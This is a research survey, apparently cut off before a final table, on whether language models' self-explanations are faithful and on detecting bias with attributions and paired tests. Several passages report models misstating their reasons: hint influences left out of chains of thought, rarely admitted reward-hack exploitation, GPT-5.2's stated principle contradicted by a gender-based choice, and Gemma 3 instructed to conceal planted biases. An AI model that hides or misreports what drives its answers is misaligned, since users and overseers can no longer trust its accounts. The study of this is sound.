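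In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that neither of two small language models predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers first collected surprising replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find out what had caused the replies. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained the two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. They trained one version of each model on 23,944 examples about itself and another version on the same number about the other model.

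The two results may be compatible. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' study saw only a question and an answer, while those in Karvonen and colleagues' study had learned from thousands of experiments on the model they were predicting. An outside model with enough evidence about another model's behaviour may not need that model's self-knowledge to predict it. The advantage of self-knowledge may also be fragile, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, since another team found one with the same two models in a narrower test.

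### When a stated principle fails

Some explanations do harm that averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the similar case wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model, and in 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models they list. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the definition also counts cases the predictors would have got wrong without an explanation.

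In one example, a car will kill four male pedestrians if it continues straight and four female pedestrians if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have expected it to continue straight.

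GPT-5.2 spared the women both times, although its explanation did not mention gender. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Chance also cannot explain most of the predictors' errors across the study. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual figure was 35.6%.

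### Influences that models leave out

Other researchers add a hint to a question, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it changes the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) drew wide attention to models' failure to mention such influences. Turpin and colleagues added suggested answers or always put the correct answers to the example questions in the same position. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

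Researchers hoped for better results from reasoning models, whose training encourages them to work through a problem in writing. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested two of them on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

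Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was a user's stated opinion.

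These percentages depend partly on how researchers define acknowledgement. Young applied three procedures to the same cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and that using a keyword is not the same as admitting an influence. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

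Explanations given after the reply can be much worse. Eftekharizadeh gave small models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. The endorsement raised the share of replies choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

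Training can make models disclose more of what influences their answers, but mainly the kinds of influence they were trained on. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded chains of thought that helped another model predict how the answer would change if the question changed. The other model's score rose by 35 points for planted hints but by only 2 for more general changes to the question. The improvement also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one.

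Results with planted hints are compatible with the positive NSGs. A hint is a single cause chosen by the researcher, often one that a good answer should ignore. The similar cases in the study by Mayne and colleagues mostly vary details that are obviously relevant to the question, such as a patient's age. A model can describe reasonably well how it uses such details and still omit an improper influence. Mayne and colleagues also argue that researchers will learn less from hint tests as models improve, because better models are less likely to follow the hints.

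### Comparing stated reasons with attributions

Self-explanations can also be compared with SHAP values. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open-weight models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences from tables of financial data. They asked each model whether a column, such as a company's profit, would affect the prediction positively, negatively or not at all. They then computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task and checked whether a column's SHAP values rose or fell as the numbers in it increased.

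When the models also had to give a brief reason, Gemma-2-9B's answers matched the SHAP values for 57% of columns, compared with 47% for Llama-3.2-3B, 37% for Mistral-7B and 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Random guessing among the three options would be right about 33% of the time. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the column names, treating "profit" as positive regardless of its effect on the prediction.

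The study is weak evidence about explanations of individual replies, because the researchers asked the models about each column in general and in a separate conversation. The models were also poor at the tasks, so there may have been no pattern in their predictions for them to describe. When a model's explanation disagrees with SHAP, either could be wrong, because SHAP values depend on the comparison cases.

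CC-SHAP computes which parts of the input influenced the answer and which influenced the wording of the explanation, then compares the two, without asking the model to rate anything. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) reports that the original method could handle only about 100 examples, and introduces a version based on LIME that can process tens of thousands. Even perfect agreement would not prove that an explanation is true, because a model could use the same parts of the input for both and still write a false explanation.

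A model's stated reasons can also conflict with one another. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, the models themselves listed the important features and proposed changes that would supposedly reverse the decision. These two self-explanations overlapped little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, and no way of phrasing the request consistently improved the overlap.

Deleting the words cited in an explanation is a more direct check, but it can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model may still label a review as positive after every opinion word has been deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. The deleted words may therefore have influenced the original answer even if deleting them does not change it.

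### Predicting behaviour and revealing its cause

A self-explanation can match a model's behaviour without describing its cause, as the stand-in model does in Rudin's rearrest example. If an agent rejects every applicant from a certain postcode but always gives lack of experience as the reason, predictions based on that reason will be wrong only for experienced applicants from that postcode, and there may be few of them.

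This limits what the NSG can establish. It penalizes a false explanation only if the test includes cases in which the stated reason and the real one lead to different answers. Swapping the genders produced such a case. Using real records makes the similar cases realistic, but in real records the stated reason and the real one often lead to the same answer.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for a self-report. It must match the model's behaviour, and it must arise from the process it describes. To study both, the researchers trained a language model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random weights for attributes such as a washing machine's noise or price, and the model saw only examples of choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model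 to state the weights.

Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights closely (correlation 0.82), but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. This second correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which internal components contributed to choosing and which to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns of contribution (1 means identical) was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

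Some accurate self-reports therefore seem to draw on the same internal information as the behaviour they describe, so researchers can sometimes test the difference between predicting and revealing a cause. But the preferences in this experiment came from narrow, artificial training, and the test requires access to the model's weights, which a customer who has only the agent's replies lacks.

When an explanation omits the expert's opinion, the text alone also cannot show whether the model ignored that opinion or used it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to find out. In the strongest result, altering an internal pattern that encoded the expert's choice had a clear effect on the explanation. However, altering a pattern fitted to scrambled data produced 61–76% of that effect, so the question remained open.

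### What a stated reason covers

An agent often explains itself with a general rule, whereas Wahde and Virgolin's first premise limits an explanation to a single event. For example, "I follow the principle of not taking active measures" applies to every dilemma of that kind. Positive NSGs mean that such statements carry some information about other cases, so self-explanations are another exception to the premise, alongside the global rules for judge models. Anyone with text-only access can obtain self-explanations.

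How far the information extends is much less certain. Mayne and colleagues let the similar cases differ from the original in up to one, three or five details, and the NSG fell with each increase. It also varied by subject, from 42.8% for predicting diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so an observer would have predicted the model's answers better without the explanations. On 2,013 pairs of questions about social stereotypes, it was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. All these tests involved choosing between fixed answers, and nobody has yet extended the measure to the free text that conversational agents usually produce.

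The car dilemma supports the second premise, that an agent may react differently to an event that looks similar. Many people would consider the two versions equivalent, and GPT-5.2's stated principle implied that it did too. The explanation therefore gave a reason to expect the same reaction to both versions, but GPT-5.2 reacted differently.

A user could instead ask the agent whether a particular change would alter its answer. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models whether removing a hint would change their answers, in a set of cases where the hint had made a difference half the time. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in at least 99% of cases, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no. It correctly identified only 19% of the hints that had changed its answers to academic questions and none of the user opinions that had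 changed its moral verdicts.

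## Whether explanations reveal bias learned from training data

A tester can remove a hint from the prompt and see whether the answer changes, but a training-data bias comes from text that the model processed long before the conversation began. An agent has such a bias only if it is biased in the descriptive sense and a pattern in the training data caused the shift in its outputs, so the same training procedure would not have produced the shift from data without that pattern.

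Suppose the screening assistant learned its formula from ten years of recruiters' decisions. If the recruiters often turned down experienced people who had been out of work, the gap penalty is a training-data bias. If a programmer wrote the penalty into the formula instead, the formula has the same bias, but the bias didn't come from training data. Candidates A and B get the same scores in both cases.

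### How bias gets from the data into an agent

One source of bias is which people and topics the training text covers. If few applicants in the recruiters' records studied abroad, the assistant has little data for scoring someone who did. For chatbots, Wahde and Virgolin note that developers can collect almost unlimited dialogue from internet sites such as Twitter, but that much of it is violent, racist or sexually explicit.

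Text can also contain misleading associations. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) mention toxic-comment detectors that rely too heavily on identity words. If many comments that name a particular group are abusive, the name itself predicts abuse in the training data, and the detector may flag a harmless comment that contains it. Such a name is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Spurious signals can also be unrelated to social groups. For example, some programs that classify film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

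Developers commonly train an agent further on example replies and on people's ratings of its replies. If the raters object to jokes about one religion but accept similar jokes about another, the agent can learn the difference even if the original training text was balanced. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training a model to follow instructions can amplify bias.

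Finally, a feature can stand in for an attribute that the text never mentions. If most of the people with gaps in the recruiters' records were mothers returning to work, the gap penalty is partly a penalty for being a woman. Proxies can also be subtler. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) draws on a psychological theory that people judge social groups by how warm and competent they seem. Language models encode both dimensions, and these can influence outputs even when a text names no group.

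### Biases with other origins

The same behaviour can have causes outside the training data. An employer might instruct the agent to reject anyone with a career gap, or the agent might retrieve an old personnel policy with the same rule. The replies could be identical to those of an agent that learned the penalty in training, but the remedy would be to edit the instruction or delete the document, and retraining might achieve nothing.

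Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, is harder to classify. It learned from its conversations with thousands of users and was making racist and sexist remarks within a few hours. Microsoft shut it down permanently. Wahde and Virgolin use Tay to illustrate the danger of unchecked data, and blame a lack of quality control in the conversations. But Tay learned this behavior from messages that users wrote after its release, so neither a check of the original data nor an explanation of any reply Tay gave before it received them could have caught those messages.

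Microsoft's developers could have examined how Tay learned, for instance by sending abusive messages to a test copy. They would have needed to anticipate hostile users, but not to understand the components of a neural network. Tay is therefore weak support for Wahde and Virgolin's fourth premise, that not understanding these components makes harmful biases harder to find before release. An agent with readable rules could have picked up the same remarks if it had learned from the same strangers without supervision.

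### Wolves, huskies and snow

The best-known evidence that explanations can expose a spurious signal comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

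The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced the prediction.

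| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see, and the ten pictures included both mistakes that revealed the classifier's reliance on it. Nearly half the students had thought of snow without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

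The same researchers got encouraging results with text. Their newsgroup program, which relied on words such as "Posting", was right 94.0% of the time on the original collection but only 57.3% on web pages about Christianity and atheism. A version they trained after removing many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the collection and 69.0% on the web pages. A developer who looked only at the usual test score would have chosen the worse program, but crowd workers who compared explanations of the two usually chose the better one.

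### Planted signals in medical images

In the wolf experiment, the researchers knew what the students were supposed to find. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who has to check a program that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the program relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images.

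The researchers trained image classifiers on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading knee arthritis, and recognising ten dog breeds. They added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class, such as hands from children before puberty.

Adding the planted signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes tested whether the model relied on it. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal, the model counted as spurious. For a normal model, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every signal and class. Comparing the two kinds of model shows what the planted signal changed, but such a comparison is rarely possible with a commercial agent.

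Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions map the pixels that influenced the output. Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as wrist bones or hospital tags, that the user defines with example images. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the output for a test image.

For each kind, the researchers measured three things:

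- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal matches an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal. Higher is better.
- **Unknown signal:** how similar the two models' explanations are for ordinary images without the signal. If they look alike, the user has no cause for concern, so lower is better.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for images with the signal. If they look alike, a user may suspect a model that ignores the signal, so lower is again better.

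The table gives results for attribution maps of hand X-rays made with four gradient-based methods. The scores measure how alike two pictures look. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Known tag | Known blur | Unknown tag | Unknown blur | False alarm, tag | False alarm, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
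| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but they mostly missed the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for normal models, which did not use it. Guided Backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but worst on the other two measures.

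The scores for an unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem, yet for three of the four methods the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so the explanations did differ. This difference would not help the engineer much, because she has only one model and nothing in its map of an untagged X-ray indicates a tag.

Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would examine, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms. Training point ranking worked if the user started from an image with the signal, because more of the top-ranked training images also had it. But a common check on such rankings, the share of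 top-ranked images from the correct class, improved for spurious models and could make a user trust those models more.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

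| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median from 4 to 3, which is the neutral answer and would not stop a release. Training point ranking produced a 3 in every condition, so it did not help people tell a good model from a bad one.

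Explanations therefore helped mainly when people already suspected the right signal and could see it. A map can highlight a hospital tag only if the image has one and the user asks about the class that the tag predicts. Someone who does not suspect tags has no reason to choose that image and class. Methods that propose concepts automatically partly address this problem. The one Adebayo and colleagues tried picked out the tag as a separate part of the image in 25% of examples, but was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

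All these experiments used images, so they are only indirect evidence about conversational agents. Some textual signals should be easier to find than a hospital tag, because a method can highlight a single word and a person can read it. Others, such as a message's length or style, are more like the blur, because they belong to the whole text rather than to any one word.

### Information that people cannot see

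Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. In a toy test, ideal maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals, but maps of pure noise scored 0.965. The measures also use different units for different kinds of explanation, so they cannot show which kind is best.

Their alternative replaces the human user with a second program, which takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model. For each signal, they trained 100 models of each kind. They then trained the second program on explanations from 70 spurious and 70 normal models and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score. Random guessing would give 50%.

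The images showed simple computer-generated shapes, some flat and some three-dimensional. The planted signal was a small square in the corner, a stripe, or random noise over the whole picture.

| Images and signal | Attribution maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
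| Three-dimensional, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| Three-dimensional, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| Three-dimensional, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score was above 50%, so the explanations contained information about the signal. For three-dimensional shapes, the program was at least 98% accurate even on maps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

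This result is compatible with Adebayo and colleagues' user study, since explanations can contain information that people fail to notice. But the second program had an advantage over the engineer because it learned from 140 models that the researchers had already sorted into spurious and normal, all with the same kind of signal. A developer who could build such a collection would already have a signal in mind. The experiment did not test whether the program could recognise a signal absent from its training examples, which it would have to do to find one that nobody suspects.

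### From an attribution to a bias

When an explanation method highlights a word such as "Muslim", a developer may conclude that the model is biased. That conclusion is justified only if the model actually depends on the word and the dependence is improper.

Explanation methods differ in whether the words they highlight are ones the model really depends on. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words that determined the label in three text datasets. In the simplest version, a single word was enough. In the others, the label depended on whether two words were both present or on their order. The researchers then measured what share of each method's highest-ranked words were planted. The table gives this share for a BERT model they trained to recognise toxic comments.

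| Method | Single word | Word plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, best version | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The methods in the top two rows use the same gradients, which give each word a long list of numbers. They differ only in how they reduce that list to a single score. Which method works better also depends on the model. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, scoring words by the gradient's overall size found only 0.37, 0.54 and 0.56 of the planted words. LIME found single words reliably in both models but was less reliable when two words mattered together. All these tests used texts that contained the planted words, so they correspond to Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known signals.

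A highlight can also result from a bias in the explanation method itself. *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports that the simplest gradient method strongly favours words at the start of a text. If messages tend to begin with the customer's name, the name may get a high score only because of its position.

Wang and colleagues tested how well attributions find social bias in programs that detect hate speech. They used online comments that mention race, gender or religion, and excluded slurs, because a slur can be a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic. For each comment *x*, they measured unfairness as

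IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) |

where *f* is the probability of the model's original verdict and the average runs over versions *x′* that name a different group, for instance "Christian" in place of "Muslim". They then checked whether comments with high unfairness also had high attribution scores for the identity words.

For racial bias in BERT, the correlation was 0.66 with a version of leave-one-out that ignores plus and minus signs. For Qwen3-4B, a small model of the type that conversational agents use, it was only 0.26. The correlations with the gradient's overall size were 0.50 for BERT and 0.32 for Qwen3-4B, and those with a version of SHAP were 0.21 and 0.02, in the same order. Methods that did well on standard tests of faithfulness were not reliably better at finding bias. Those tests remove words, whereas unfairness depends on what happens when one group's name replaces another's.

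A moderate correlation can still be useful for filtering. Wang and colleagues used the gradient's size to flag half of Qwen3-4B's 4,000 verdicts on comments about race. Naming a different group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points for the flagged verdicts and 0.09 for the rest. Asking a language model to identify the biased verdicts worked less well. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86, which were less biased on average than those it didn't flag. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B flagged 399, with an average change of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

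These are good results for attributions, but the researchers had supplied a list of identity words, so they already knew where to look. The list did not have to be complete. For gender, a few pronouns worked almost as well as 222 words for each gender. But someone still has to decide that gender is worth checking, and a list of identity words would miss bias tied to a phrase such as "a year out of work".

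### From a bias to its source

Suppose a developer has established that the word "Muslim" makes a program more likely to call a comment toxic. The word's attribution score does not show whether the program learned this from the original text, from people's ratings or from an instruction, because all three could produce the same score. Tracing the bias to its source requires evidence about the training.

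*UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for suspicious patterns in the training examples and then tests whether the model uses them. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 88.5% of the training examples, the two sentences shared more than two words, and this overlap was associated with the answer "yes". In tests of the overlap's effect, the probability of that answer changed by an average of 15 percentage points. Of the ten patterns the researchers selected, six influenced both tested models and three influenced only BERT. Because word overlap is a relation between two sentences, a map of highlighted words might not reveal it.

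*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) looks for the stages of training that taught a model a spurious signal. The experiments included face images in which hair colour was associated with gender, and online comments in which toxicity was associated with the group mentioned. The researchers estimated how much each stage had contributed to the model's ability to predict the spurious feature, then retrained the model without the most influential stages. This ability fell without the stages that had strengthened it and rose without those that had weakened it.

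Retraining a model without part of its training data directly tests whether a bias comes from that part. This is practical for small classifiers. For a large conversational agent, tracing a reply to particular training texts usually requires estimates that take less computation than retraining, as well as access to the weights and the data.

### From a clean explanation to an unbiased agent

The weakest inference people draw from explanations is that an agent is unbiased because an explanation highlights only sensible words. The text may not contain the word that triggers the bias, as with candidate A and the gap. The bias may work through a proxy that looks sensible, or the method may miss the signal, as most methods did with the blurred background. A provider can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

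Honest attempts to remove a bias can also make some explanations less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for relying on identity words, and used an attribution method to measure that reliance. This often reduced unfairness with little loss of accuracy, so attributions can help correct a bias that developers already know about. But attention-based explanations became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Leave-one-out and some gradient methods still worked. Developers who use an explanation method to correct a model should therefore check the result with a different one.

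A change in the explanations is not a reliable sign of a change in bias. El Kacemi and colleagues worked with a language model that predicts which human rights a case at the European Court of Human Rights concerns. They added a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes and repeated the training with five random seeds. The average gap in predictions between cases that mentioned ethnic minorities and other cases barely changed, from 0.119 to 0.117, but SHAP's explanations became less faithful. Keeping only the 5% of words that SHAP ranked highest shifted the predicted probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.128 before the penalty. The researchers identified the groups by searching for keywords, which is a rough method, so the result does not show that the model was fair.

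Developers choosing between several versions of a model could pick the one whose explanations give identity words the least weight. Wang and colleagues tested this strategy on seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each larger language model. They compared it with a simpler approach, swapping the identity words in a few hundred comments and measuring how much the verdicts changed. No explanation method consistently identified the fairest version as well as the simpler approach did. For the larger models, the simpler approach ranked the versions perfectly, usually with less computation than the explanations needed.

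Swapping words requires no understanding of the model's components, so this result is evidence against the stronger reading of Wahde and Virgolin's third premise, that people can spot bias only if they understand those components. However, someone still has to choose which words to swap.

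## Testing for bias before release by comparing paired inputs

A paired test compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as a first name, a religion or a career gap. The tester needs only text access to the model. If the outputs differ systematically, the attribute affects them, which is bias in the descriptive sense. The test's ability to detect bias without examining what the agent has learned is the strongest objection to Wahde and Virgolin's third premise, that spotting a bias depends on understanding the agent's learned components.

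For example, the explanations of candidate A's score do not distinguish the two screening assistants, but one extra run with a gap added to A's text does.

However, a result for one text may not hold for others. The table shows the effect of adding a gap to each of the four texts the original assistant could receive.

| The text mentions | Score without a gap | Score with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a degree nor experience | 0.1 | 0.1 |
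| A degree only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Experience only | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A tester who started from an applicant without experience would have concluded that gaps do not matter. It is safer to make the same change in many different texts.

Comparing real applicants with and without employment gaps would be less conclusive, because people who have been out of work may also differ in age or occupation. In a pair, only the gap differs, so any difference in the output comes from the gap or from chance.

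### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose a bank's agent assesses 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion and once with one linking them to a majority religion. It makes the same decision both times for 2,250 applications. Of the other 250, it approves only the minority version in 171 and only the majority version in 79.

The size of the effect is the difference between these two counts, divided by the number of pairs: (171 − 79)/2,500, or about 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain it. If religion made no difference, each split pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* splits in one direction and *c* in the other, the test computes

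z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here *z* is 92/√250, or about 5.8. If religion had no influence, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred million tests. Pairs with matching decisions do not enter the formula because they contain no evidence about the direction of an effect.

With only 100 pairs, ten might split, seven in one direction and three in the other. The estimated effect would be slightly larger, at 4 points, but *z* would be only about 1.3. Ten coin tosses give a result at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time, so the tester could not rule out chance.

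A single application reveals even less. In nine cases out of ten, changing the religion would not change the decision. In almost a third of the remaining cases, the agent would favour the majority applicant, the opposite of its overall tendency. Likewise, an explanation of one decision might correctly identify religion as the deciding factor, but it would not show whether religion usually helps or harms people like that applicant.

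Some paired inputs get different results only because the agent picks its words partly at random. These chance differences are equally likely in either direction, so they make a real effect harder to detect but do not create a false one on average.

### Asking chatbots about social groups

Loan decisions are easier to count than a chatbot's free text. Wan, Wang and colleagues published an automated test for chatbots in *BiasAsker* (2023), a year after Wahde and Virgolin's survey. They listed 841 social groups, from Thai people to bartenders, and 8,110 properties that people attribute to such groups, such as being poor or violent. The properties came from annotated posts on Twitter, Reddit and hate sites. A program combined groups and properties into questions.

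BiasAsker looks for two kinds of bias. An agent shows absolute bias if it directly states that one group is better or worse than another. To find relative bias, BiasAsker uses a paired test, asking the same questions about different groups and comparing the answers. For example, an agent might answer yes to three questions about one group's wealth but to only one of them when asked about another group.

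The wording of a question can affect whether a chatbot reveals a bias. Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing did not reveal a bias when asked which of two groups was more stupid, but did when asked which was smarter. Commercial chatbots often filter hostile questions, so Wan and colleagues replaced the negative properties with their opposites.

Wan and colleagues tested eight commercial systems and two research models. On average, 20% of the questions triggered biased behaviour, and the highest rate was 32.83%. Like Wahde and Virgolin, they think the opacity of these systems makes them harder to evaluate, but their own test needs only questions and answers.

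Questions like these show what an agent will say about groups. A developer could train the agent to decline all such questions without changing how it treats an applicant who belongs to one of those groups. The list of groups would also miss a bias against career gaps, as a list of identity words would.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, automate the choice of attributes. They look for what they call unverbalized biases, attributes that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason in its chain of thought. The procedure works as follows:

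1. A program sorts the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 texts and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. It does not see any of the tested model's replies.
2. For each attribute, the language model writes instructions for adding it to a text, for removing it, and for recognising it in a chain of thought. Another model discards attributes whose variations would change something else as well.
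3. The tested model answers the original inputs. If it cites an attribute as a reason in more than 30% of its replies, the program drops that attribute.
4. The tested model answers both versions of about 200 inputs, and the program applies McNemar's test. It also drops the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs that split.
5. The program repeats the test with more inputs, doubling the number per group each time, until it has a clear result or runs out of inputs.

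Testing many attributes raises the risk of false alarms. With 50 attributes that have no effect and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92% if the tests were independent. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes. For 50 attributes, each test needs a p-value below 0.001, which requires a *z* of about 3.3 instead of 2.

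With the correction, a test with few pairs will rarely detect a small effect. If 10% of pairs split and the true effect is 3.7 points, as in the bank example, a test needs about 800 pairs for the expected *z* to reach 3.3.

Checking the results after every round would also make false positives more likely, so the threshold is stricter in the early rounds. After a fraction *t* of the inputs, *z* must exceed the final threshold divided by √t. With 50 attributes, *z* must exceed 6.6 after a quarter of the inputs. The program also abandons an attribute if its simulated chance of reaching significance is below 1%. The two stopping rules save about a third of the runs. Without them, testing 50 attributes on 2,500 pairs would take 250,000 replies.

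To test the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes. They also told it not to mention the bias in its reasoning in 40 cases, and to state it openly in another 40. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones.

The planted biases came from instructions, not from training data, and a paired test, like an attribution score, cannot tell the two apart.

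### What seven models favoured

The study had models decide whom to interview, whether to approve a loan and whom to admit to a university. The résumés came from an earlier study, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. The models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table lists the attributes that raised acceptance rates but that a model rarely mentioned in its reasons. The last column gives the increase in percentage points.

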